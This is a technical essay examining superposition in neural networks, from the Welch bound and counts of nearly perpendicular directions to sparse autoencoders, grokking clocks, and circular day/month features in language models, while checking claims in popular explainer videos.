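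Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing too. When trained on the usual squared errors, the network still ignored half the features. They then raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more heavily. An error of 1 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 when squared, but a hundred times as much when raised to the fourth power. With this change, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

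The trained network gave each feature a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output changed to the other feature in every pair they tested. These sets of neurons resemble the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues describe. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the result depended on the scoring rule, and language models are trained with a different one. Some trained networks also differ from the theory. Most theoretical designs use weights that are mostly zero, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in networks trained to compute ANDs of pairs.

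For real language models the evidence is less direct. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for the error correction that Hänni and colleagues' theory predicts. They shifted activation vectors at an early layer of six models and measured the change near the end. Small shifts had little effect, and it took a smaller shift to produce a change along a likely feature direction, such as gender or wealth, than along a mixture of two. Random directions showed no such difference. The effect is small, since the formula fitted to the results implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a shift only about 5% larger to produce the same change. A model that only stored features in superposition might also benefit from correcting errors, and the experiment didn't measure how many functions a layer computes.

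## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space

Sanderson's answer to the shortage of neurons depends on how many nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold. In the video version of Sanderson and Sun's lesson, he illustrates this with a short Python program that starts with 10,000 random 100-dimensional vectors and repeatedly nudges them closer to perpendicular with one another. He then zooms in on a plot of the angles between all the pairs, which seem to lie between 89 and 91 degrees. That would be 100 times as many nearly perpendicular directions as dimensions, in a space much smaller than GPT-3's.

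The picture was wrong, and the written lesson corrects it. Sanderson and Sun explain that some pairs of vectors, "hiding in the wings of the plot", had dot products near 1 or −1, so they were almost parallel or opposite. The program had used "a bad cost function", which hardly penalised such pairs. Sanderson now thinks that the set of vectors the picture was meant to show doesn't exist, although the correction gives their number as 100,000 instead of 10,000. The written lesson keeps the general claim that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but loosens "nearly perpendicular" to mean 85 to 95 degrees.

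### Why the picture was impossible

A short proof shows that Sanderson is right to doubt the picture. The result is called the Welch bound, after the mathematician Lloyd Welch, not Stephen Welch of Welch Labs.

Take N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Make a table with d rows and d columns, in which the entry in row a and column b is the sum, over all the vectors, of coordinate a times coordinate b. The entries on the diagonal add up the squared coordinates of every vector, so their total is N. If d numbers have a total of N, their squares have a total of at least N²/d. The squares of all the entries in the table also have the same total as the squared dot products of all the vectors with one another, so

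Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≥ N²/d

This sum counts each pair in both orders and each vector with itself. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, it must be at least 1,000,000. The vectors paired with themselves contribute 10,000, so the roughly 100 million ordered pairs of different vectors must contribute at least 990,000. But two vectors within one degree of perpendicular have a dot product of at most 0.01745, whose square is about 0.0003. If every pair of different vectors were that close to perpendicular, these pairs would contribute at most about 30,000.

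The same inequality shows that at most 103 vectors could have produced Sanderson's picture in 100 dimensions. With 10,000 vectors, at least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs, or about one in a hundred, must lie outside the range from 89 to 91 degrees, even if each of those pairs is exactly parallel or opposite. The lesson says only that "a few pairs" were outside it.

*Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a viewer's notes on the film, includes what appears to be Sanderson's program. The program's loss is the sum, over all pairs of vectors, of the amount by which the size of the dot product exceeds 0.01. A parallel pair therefore adds only about ten times as much to the loss as a pair with a dot product of 0.11. The program can lower the loss by making some pairs parallel if this makes enough other pairs perpendicular.

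The extreme case is 100 bundles of 100 vectors, with each bundle lying along its own axis. About 1% of the pairs are then parallel, and the rest are exactly perpendicular. The table compares this arrangement with random directions under three ways of scoring a pair.

| Average cost per pair | Random directions | 100 bundles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the dot product above 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.0098 |
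| Dot product squared | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Dot product to the fourth power | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |

Sanderson's loss is much lower for the bundles than for the other arrangement. Squaring the dot products instead gives the two arrangements almost the same loss, because both are at or near the minimum the Welch bound allows. The bundles have a clearly higher loss only with powers above two.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, used powers between 40 and 60, so that the worst pairs dominated the cost. A formula fitted to the results gives the largest dot product ε for k optimised vectors in d dimensions as

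ε = √(1.293 ln(k/d)/d)

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions this is 0.24, so the angles would range from about 76 to 104 degrees. This is a slight extrapolation, because Guha's sets had at most 8,000 vectors in spaces this small. Without optimisation, the worst of the 50 million pairs would typically be about 32 degrees from perpendicular. A correct demonstration would therefore have reduced the largest deviation from about 32 degrees to about 14, which is a real improvement but makes a much less striking picture.

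### Exponential growth from coin flips

The film attributes the exponential growth to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is a theorem about distances. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, gives a common version. A linear map can take any k points into n dimensions while changing the squared distance between any two of them by at most a fraction ε, provided that

n > 8 ln(k)/ε²

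The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. The lemma gives nearly perpendicular directions if one starts with N exactly perpendicular vectors in N dimensions and maps them into a smaller space. The distances hardly change, so the angles hardly change either. The dot products can grow to about 2ε, so ε has to be about half the largest acceptable dot product.

The lemma is correct but guarantees very little at the sizes of real models. Luisto finds that in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it guarantees 13 directions with dot products up to about a third, even though the coordinate axes already provide 768 that are exactly perpendicular. The same method guarantees fewer than 20 directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions when the angles must be at least 85 degrees. The guarantee is weak because the lemma has to work for every possible set of points, while a network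 needs only one good set of directions.

Garg and colleagues use a more direct argument. Give each vector d entries, and choose each entry as +1/√d or −1/√d by flipping a coin. Every vector then has length 1. The dot product of two vectors is the average of d independent values of +1 or −1, so it is usually about 1/√d in size. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it is larger than some tolerance μ:

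P(|v·w| > μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2)

With m vectors there are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this is less than 1, at least one sequence of coin flips must give a set with no bad pair. Such a set therefore exists for every m below

e^(dμ²/4)

This is the exponential growth Sanderson describes. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of vectors. But the exponent also contains μ², so the number of vectors depends heavily on the permitted angle. μ² is about 0.0076 at 85 degrees and 0.0003 at 89 degrees, so the stricter angle needs about 25 times as many dimensions to guarantee the same number of vectors. For Sanderson's 100 dimensions and 89 degrees, the formula gives 1.008 vectors.

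The effect is easy to see in larger spaces. In Morning Coffee's *Testing the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024), a viewer of one of Sanderson's videos generated 100,000 random vectors in 12,000 dimensions and computed every dot product. The largest was 0.057, so the two closest vectors were 86.75 degrees apart. The film's program failed to produce a set of nearly perpendicular vectors, but this experiment succeeded without optimisation because it used 120 times as many dimensions.

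### Checking Yoder's figures

The written lesson lists estimates that a viewer, Nick Yoder, sent Sanderson after the film appeared. The coin-flip argument is too crude to test all of them, but two refinements help.

Let P be the exact fraction of directions that are too close to a given vector or its opposite. If one chooses m vectors at random, the expected number of bad pairs, in which one vector is too close to the other or its opposite, is about m²P/2. This reaches 1 when m is about √(2/P). Alternatively, one can choose the vectors one at a time and reject any that are too close to an earlier one or its opposite. After N choices, the forbidden regions cover at most a fraction NP of all directions, so there is room for another vector while N is below 1/P.

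| Angle and dimensions | Yoder's estimate | All at random | One at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85°, 12,288 | Well over 40 billion, likely over 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 85°, 116,000 | Well over 10¹⁰⁰, likely over 10¹⁶⁰ | 10⁹⁷ | Over 10¹⁹³ |
| 89°, 250,000 | Growth becomes interesting above this size | 9 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Yoder's estimates for 85 degrees therefore hold, including the ones he calls only likely. The lesson's description of 116,000 dimensions as "within reason" for GPT-4 and later models is harder to support. Luisto's list of model sizes gives GPT-4's as undisclosed, and the largest known size in it is 18,432 dimensions, for Google's PaLM.

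The estimate for 89 degrees is too pessimistic. Choosing vectors one at a time can fit more vectors than dimensions once the space has about 61,000 dimensions, and at 250,000 dimensions the number of vectors is already enormous.

Sets of vectors with a regular structure outnumber the dimensions in much lower-dimensional spaces. Luisto points out that a vector whose entries are all equal is nearly perpendicular to every coordinate axis, and so is one whose entries alternate in sign. When the number of dimensions is a power of two, there is a family of such vectors. The construction starts with the pattern (1). Each pattern then produces two patterns twice as long, one by repeating it and the other by repeating it with the second copy's signs reversed. This gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), then four patterns of length four, and so on. The patterns of each length are all perpendicular to one another.

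In 4,096 dimensions there are 4,096 patterns. When scaled to length 1, each has a dot product of 1/64 or −1/64 with every axis. Together, the patterns and axes make 8,192 vectors, with every pair within 0.9 degrees of perpendicular. That is only twice the number of dimensions, but this construction needs far fewer than 250,000 dimensions. In much smaller spaces, the Welch bound rules out any large gain. For example, 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,437 vectors if every pair must be within one degree of perpendicular.

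Nobody knows the exact maximum for most of these cases. The question is closely related to the problem of packing spheres as densely as possible, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions, including 3, 8 and 24. Luisto calculates a simple upper limit by dividing the area of a high-dimensional sphere by the area that each direction occupies. In 768 dimensions, with dot products up to 0.1, this limit is about 10¹³⁴ directions, but people seem able to achieve only between a thousand and a hundred thousand. The same method gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly perpendicular directions, although the true maximum is 768.

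### How many features can be active at once

Even a correct count of directions gives only the number of features a network could have, not the number it can use at once. The written lesson never mentions that features must be rarely active. The word "sparse" appears only in "sparse autoencoder", a search term Sanderson and Sun recommend. They do say one has to "tolerate some noise", but the amount of noise depends on how many features are active.

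Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and their directions are random. An inactive feature should read 0, but its reading is the sum of its dot products with the k active directions. Each dot product is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average square is 1/d. Since the dot products are independent, their average squares add up to k/d, and the typical error is

√(k/d)

With 100 active features in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the typical error from interference is 0.09, compared with a true reading of 1. If the network has a billion features, the largest error will by chance be about six times the typical one.

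| Active features | Typical error | Largest error among a billion features | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | None |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.56 | About 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1.8 | About 40 million |

In the last row, only one feature in a million is active, and the readings are still useless for identifying the active ones. The total number of features affects the error much less than the number active at once. With 100 active features, reducing the total from a billion to a thousand only lowers the largest error from 0.56 to about 0.31. The film therefore emphasises the total, which a network can increase with little added error, and leaves out the number active at once, which raises the error most.

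Arranging the directions more carefully would not lower the typical error. The Welch bound implies that when there are many more features than dimensions, the average squared dot product can't fall noticeably below 1/d. A better arrangement can only make the overlaps more even, or place them between features that rarely occur together. Rescaling the activation vector, as language models do between steps, doesn't help either. Vompa points out that it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

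These estimates treat the interference as normally distributed. Vompa tested that approximation with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination. The approximation became accurate as failures became rare, as they must be in a network that works.

### The worst combination

Interference can be much larger than √(k/d) if the dot products have the same sign. At 85 degrees, each dot product can be as large as 0.087, so six active features are enough to produce an error above 0.5. This is why a linear reading that must work for every combination of k features needs nearly k² dimensions.

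More exactly, Garg and colleagues proved that with m features in total and a fixed permitted error, the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

The proof starts from a table that shows how strongly the reading of each feature responds to every feature, including itself. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and ideally all the others would be 0. But the table comes from vectors with only d entries, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table must contain a large off-diagonal entry if d is too small. This applies to any sufficiently large group of features, so every such group contains at least one pair that interferes.

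Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that enough pairs interfere for some feature to interfere with 2k others. For at least k of those, the interference has the same sign. If these k features are all active at once, their interference adds up to more than the permitted error.

The table gives the sizes for 100 active features out of a billion and a permitted error of 0.5. Compressed sensing, the nonlinear method that Olah described to Fridman, needs far fewer dimensions.

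| Method | What it has to recover | Dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed sensing | Every combination | About 1,600, times a constant |
| Linear reading, Vompa's condition | A given combination, with a 1% chance of failure | About 21,000 |
| Linear reading, coin-flip directions | Every combination | About 3.3 million |

The two numbers for linear readings are sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions are fewer than Vompa's condition requires, which is consistent with the roughly 15 false readings in the earlier table. Yet at 85 degrees the same space has room for more than 10²¹ directions, so a viewer who knows only that number would expect a billion features to cause no problems.

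### Features that are far from perpendicular

The film also implies that features need nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues show that this isn't strictly true, because a network can store a feature along one direction and read it with another. The vector for reading each feature only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others.

Two features in a plane can both be read exactly, even when both are active and their directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. Taking the dot product with (1, −4/3) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while taking it with (0, 5/3) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy".

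Garg and colleagues extend the idea to many more features than dimensions. They start with a nearly perpendicular direction cᵢ for each feature, and two extra directions a and b that are nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. They store feature i along cᵢ + λa and read it with cᵢ + λb. The shared part λa makes all the stored directions similar, but it hardly affects the readings because it is nearly perpendicular to the reading vectors. If λ is 1, any two stored directions are about 60 degrees apart, and the readings can still be made as accurate as needed. This takes more dimensions, up to 16 times as many in their construction.

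This freedom depends on using longer vectors. If all the vectors for storing and reading have length 1, a network can read features accurately only if the two vectors for each feature point in almost the same direction and different features are nearly perpendicular. So Sanderson's picture is right for a network that keeps its vectors short, but a small angle between two features doesn't prove that a network confuses them.

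Luisto calculated the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between the token vectors of several models. The average was 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. For one version of BERT, an older language model, it was 0.44, or about 64 degrees. A large component shared by all the token vectors could produce such averages. Luisto also suggests that most tokens are mixtures of more basic directions, in which case the angles between them would be poor evidence of the angles between features.

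### Does the extra room explain scaling?

Sanderson also concludes that superposition "might partially explain" why models improve so much with size. He says a space with ten times as many dimensions can store "way, way more" than ten times as many independent ideas. The written lesson drops the word "partially". It also says that language models benefit from nearly perpendicular directions, while the film says only that they might.

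The geometry is correct when the space is large and the allowed angle is generous. But it explains scaling only if a shortage of directions is what limits smaller models, which is unlikely. Even GPT-3 would run out of parameters long before it ran out of directions. At 85 degrees, its space has room for more than 10²¹ directions. Specifying each one takes 12,288 numbers, so even if all 175 billion parameters did nothing else, they could specify only about 14 million separate directions.

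In a network with a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions, not exponentially. A network with ten times as many dimensions therefore has about 100 times as many parameters, enough to specify ten times as many directions separately. If the network builds its directions from shared parts, it can have more, and Adler and Shavit's limit on computing features would allow nearly 100 times as many. That is more than ten times as many, as Sanderson says, but because of the number of weights rather than the exponential growth in nearly perpendicular directions.

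The Welch bound suggests a different way superposition could help larger models. If a model already represents many more features than it has dimensions, giving it ten times as many dimensions for the same features cuts the smallest possible average squared overlap to about a tenth. This makes the features easier to read. Error that falls by a fixed factor whenever size grows by a fixed factor follows a power law, the general form of the scaling laws researchers have measured for language models. This explanation doesn't require the number of ideas to grow exponentially, but a match in form is weak evidence about the cause.

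Guha's measurements give some support to this second explanation. For each of dozens of open models, Guha estimated how much the token vectors can overlap by adding two standard deviations to the mean of their cosine similarities. The models fell into two groups, one above 0.2 and one below about 0.1. In the second group, models with more dimensions tended to have less overlap.

Larger models seem to give up much of the capacity that extra dimensions could add, in exchange for cleaner separation between directions. If they used those dimensions mainly to store more directions, one might expect the overlap to stay the same. By Guha's formulas, keeping it at 0.09 while going from 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions would increase the capacity thirtyfold. Guha suggests that larger models may need the stability of cleaner separation, or that there may be a limit to how many directions are useful.

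A simpler possibility is that larger models have angles closer to 90° because they have more dimensions, without any pressure to separate features. Random vectors also become more perpendicular as the number of dimensions d grows, because their typical dot product is 1/√d. Guha notes that the distributions in trained models closely resemble those at the random start of training.

The formulas also leave the capacity of a given model very uncertain. For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and an estimated overlap of 0.0645, Guha reports room for about 40 million directions. The simpler formula, used above for Sanderson's demonstration, gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. Both formulas fit the experimental data closely, but the experiments used at most 32,000 vectors, so both numbers are large extrapolations. Guha therefore recommends using capacity only to compare models, and warns that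 having room for directions doesn't mean a model has learned to use them.

Guha also compares Llama 2's tokens with random vectors to argue that training packs directions much better than chance, but the comparison is unfair to the random vectors. Guha calculates that only about 277 random vectors would fit if no pair could have a similarity above 0.0645, while Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. That threshold is two standard deviations above the mean similarity between Llama 2's tokens, so about 2% of the model's own pairs exceed it if the similarities are roughly normal. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the mean plus two standard deviations is about 0.03, which is closer to perpendicular than Llama 2's tokens. These tokens are therefore not an example of optimisation producing better sets than chance, although Guha's own experiments show that it can.

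Only a few of the models had more than 6,000 dimensions, and one of the largest, Llama 2 70B, went against the trend with an overlap of almost 0.1. Token vectors may also differ from the features inside the model. To isolate the effect of extra dimensions, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their number of dimensions, which Guha considered too expensive.

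## Welch Labs on sparse autoencoders and on clock-like features

Stephen Welch has made two films about attempts to find out which directions a model uses, out of the billions its space has room for. *The Dark Matter of AI* (23 December 2024, 24 minutes) is about sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for features that each have one direction. *The most complex model we actually understand*, released a year later, is about a network whose features are circles.

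### From neurons to steering

According to a viewer's notes on Welch Labs' first film, Welch starts with Olah's phrase "dark matter" for features that nobody has yet extracted from a model. He introduces Gemma, a family of open models from Google, and follows the residual stream through the 26 layers of one of them. He then covers polysemantic neurons, superposition as an explanation for them, sparse autoencoders as a way to separate the features, and steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by fixing a feature's value.

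Welch introduces superposition as a hypothesis about why neurons in language models have more mixed meanings than neurons in vision models. The notes describe the dark matter with more confidence, as features that researchers know exist. Models do contain facts for which researchers have found no latent. But as with Olah's example of Italy, a model could store information about a particular café without giving it a direction of its own.

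The contrast with vision models is also overstated. According to the notes, neurons in vision models cleanly detect things like faces and cars, but Olah's own example is a vision model that spreads its representation of cars across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Steering makes a persuasive ending because viewers can watch the output change. It is good evidence that a direction affects the output, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction as a unit, especially if the researchers push a latent to a value it never reaches on ordinary text.

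Gemma is a convenient example because anyone can repeat the experiments with Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. Google DeepMind (2024) released the collection in July 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, which researchers train on activation vectors from a model that they leave unchanged. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form, where x is an activation vector, z is the list of latents and x̂ is the reconstruction:

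z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which has many more latents than x has entries. It subtracts a constant vector from x, takes the dot product of the result with one direction per latent, and adds a bias to each dot product. The function σ then sets most of the latents to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results.

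Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty S:

L = |x − x̂|² + S(z)

Autoencoders differ in how they keep the number of active latents low.

| Type | What σ does | What S adds to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Sets negative values to 0 | λ times the sum of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0 | Nothing |
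| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to 0 | λ times the number of active latents |

A small example uses the activation vector x = (1.3, 1.5) and a TopK autoencoder with four latents and k = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, all biases are zero and each latent has the same direction in the encoder and decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Value after TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
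| A | (1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0 |

The decoder outputs 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The error is (0.11, −0.08). Its squared length is 0.02, about 0.5% of the squared length of x.

Latents A and B could have reproduced x exactly, at values of 1.3 and 1.5, but that would have taken two active latents. Training an autoencoder with a ReLU and a penalty of λ = 0.1 also favours C alone. The loss would be 0.28 with A and B together, all of it from the penalty, but is about 0.22 with C, including the reconstruction error. Because the penalty is on the sum of the latents' values, setting every active latent slightly too low also reduces the loss. Engels, Smith and Tegmark say that the newer types shrink their reconstructions less, though Gemma Scope's are still about 10% shorter than the original vectors.

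To steer with latent D, researchers would choose a value for it, such as 3, and add 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) to the activation vector. The model then continues computing from the changed vector.

The loss rewards sparsity and not meaning, so researchers have to label a latent after training by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A label such as "sarcasm" for latent C would be their interpretation of those texts.

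### Two kinds of dark matter

Olah explains his phrase in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had used a sparse autoencoder to find 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. If each has its own feature, that suggests Claude has at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

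Engels, Smith and Tegmark use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activation vector that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which researchers can measure directly. This is easy to confuse with the other meaning, features nobody has found, but those features need not cause much reconstruction error. If a billion missing features are each active on one token in a hundred million, a typical activation vector contains about ten of them, and together they could explain a lot of the error. If each is active on only one token in ten billion, about nine vectors in ten contain none, so most of the error must have another cause.

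Earlier work at OpenAI gave reason to suspect another cause, because it found that reconstruction error falls as autoencoders get wider but seems to level off above zero. To investigate, Engels, Smith and Tegmark ran published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activation vectors and measured how well a linear map could predict each error vector from the original activation vector.

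A missing feature should produce this kind of predictable error. If the autoencoder has no latent for a direction that is roughly perpendicular to the others, the error is the part of the activation vector that lies along that direction, and a linear map can extract it. The best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the model, the layer and the autoencoder. A linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

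The linear part of the error shrank as autoencoders got wider, as one would expect if wider autoencoders learn features that narrower ones miss. In the middle layers of Gemma, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across several orders of magnitude of width, with the number of active latents held fixed. In some other layers it fell a little.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether this nonlinear part also consists of undiscovered features by training new autoencoders on the two parts separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. These differences are small. In a more informative test, they kept the original autoencoder's directions but replaced its one-step encoder with a slower method that chooses latents over several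 steps. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This result counts somewhat against Vompa's suggestion that a better reading method would reveal much more, although the slower method could use only directions the autoencoder had already learned.

They conclude that the nonlinear error probably doesn't consist of linear features that a larger autoencoder would find. The error still matters, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. Olah's telescope analogy therefore fits this part of the error poorly, because a bigger telescope of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

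### Adding on a clock face

The network in Welch's second film is much smaller than Gemma. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. OpenAI's researchers had trained small transformers on tasks like this. As Quanta Magazine (2024) explains, people normally stop training when a network's errors on new examples start to rise, which shows that it has begun to memorise. According to a story that Welch Labs could not confirm with the team, somebody left a network training over a holiday and returned to find that it could solve problems that were not in its training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

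Arithmetic with remainders works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. A network could represent the hour as a strength along one direction, but then 12 and 1 would be at opposite ends, even though they are an hour apart. No other single line solves the problem. For example, height on the clock face is the same at 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock, so telling them apart requires a second number, the distance to the left or right. Twelve separate on–off directions could also represent the hour. But if they were perpendicular, 1 would be no more similar to 2 than to 7, and the directions themselves wouldn't help the network add.

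With two numbers per hour, the network can use standard formulas from trigonometry. If a and b are the angles of two hours, measured clockwise from 12, then

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 o'clock the angle is 270 degrees, so the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 hours the angle is 150 degrees, so the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock, so the answer wraps around without any division.

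The network in the film uses several clocks that turn at different speeds, because one clock can't separate 113 answers clearly. Suppose the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one. On a clock that goes round once every 113 steps, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. On a clock that turns four times as fast, the neighbours score about 0.975, but answers off by 28 now score 0.998. At every speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one, but which ones do so depends on the speed, so adding the scores from several clocks makes the correct answer stand out.

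There is strong evidence that the network uses these clocks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the study behind the film, Nanda and colleagues (2023) removed the few important frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed the other 95%, performance improved slightly. They also tracked the clocks forming during training. The loss measured without the important frequencies changed steadily well before the network's answers to new problems improved, so grokking is a gradual process inside the network even though the improvement looks sudden.

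Welch's title still goes a little too far. The trigonometric formulas require multiplying numbers from the two inputs, and attention and ReLU can both do this approximately. Welch writes in the film's description that he found more evidence of multiplication in the attention layer than in the ReLU neurons, where he understands Nanda and colleagues to place it. He also lists his simplifications, including a term he left out of one formula to avoid explaining negative frequencies. On whole numbers that term equals another product of cosines at the same speed, so the omission does no harm. Nanda, reviewing his earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, says that people often overrate the work and that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

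The clock is not the only solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead to a different algorithm for the same task, and that one network may run several algorithms in parallel.

### Days and months in language models

A network trained only to compute remainders might form circles because it has nothing else to learn. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in ordinary language models. They grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then reconstructed activation vectors from each group separately. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order. Other groups gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth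 century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle in the activation vectors doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

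To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation vector at the word "Monday". They moved its position on the circle to the ideal position of another day and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts. If the model computes its answer from the circle, the answer should change to match the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

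In the first film, viewers learn that researchers steer a model by changing a feature's strength. When the days of the week lie on a circle, however, a longer vector in Monday's direction still means Monday, and reaching Tuesday takes a rotation.

Later work shows that the intervention is weaker evidence than it might seem. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as a circle at the word "August", but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, not by turning the circle.

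Feucht and colleagues' best evidence comes from moving part of the activation vector between prompts. When they moved the model's intermediate result for six months after August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, but never a month. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, it answered February. The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but they could find no circle for the answer there, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25. Sometimes the model gets the sum right but the month wrong. For twenty months after October, it often reaches 30 internally but fails to convert it to the correct month.

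This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because changing "August" to "May" on the input circle would change the answer however the model adds, as long as it first reads the month from the circle. The circles involved in layer 18's computation represent ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The model also uses these neurons for days, hours and plain sums.

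### Seven points or a ring

Anthropic's 2024 notes suggested a way to test whether the places between the days mean anything. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a truly continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found something like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

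Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model mostly represented the time of day along another direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation vector halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted for a train's departure hardly changed. An equally large change outside the plane moved the prediction by one to two hours.

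They also moved the vector steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. In ordinary web text, the vectors also clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps.

Seven separate points in a plane resemble the original picture of superposition. In a regular heptagon, the value along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days. A bias of −0.62 and a ReLU would leave only Monday, much as in the toy model's pentagon. Prieto and colleagues' ring of months also came from twelve features with one direction each. So the days of the week, the best-known example of a circular feature, may be seven overlapping features whose order reflects how similar they are. That explanation doesn't work for the network that adds on a clock face, because its algorithm needs the two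 coordinates of the circle.

### A curve for counting characters

Welch ends the second film with a better case for continuous features in a large model. Claude 3.5 Haiku can detect when a line of text with a fixed width is about to run out of room, even though its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activation vectors for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance.

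A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so a researcher who used only that probe could easily conclude that the model counts along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain the model's curved representation of the count as a compromise. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would be wasteful, but a single line would put similar counts too close together to distinguish.

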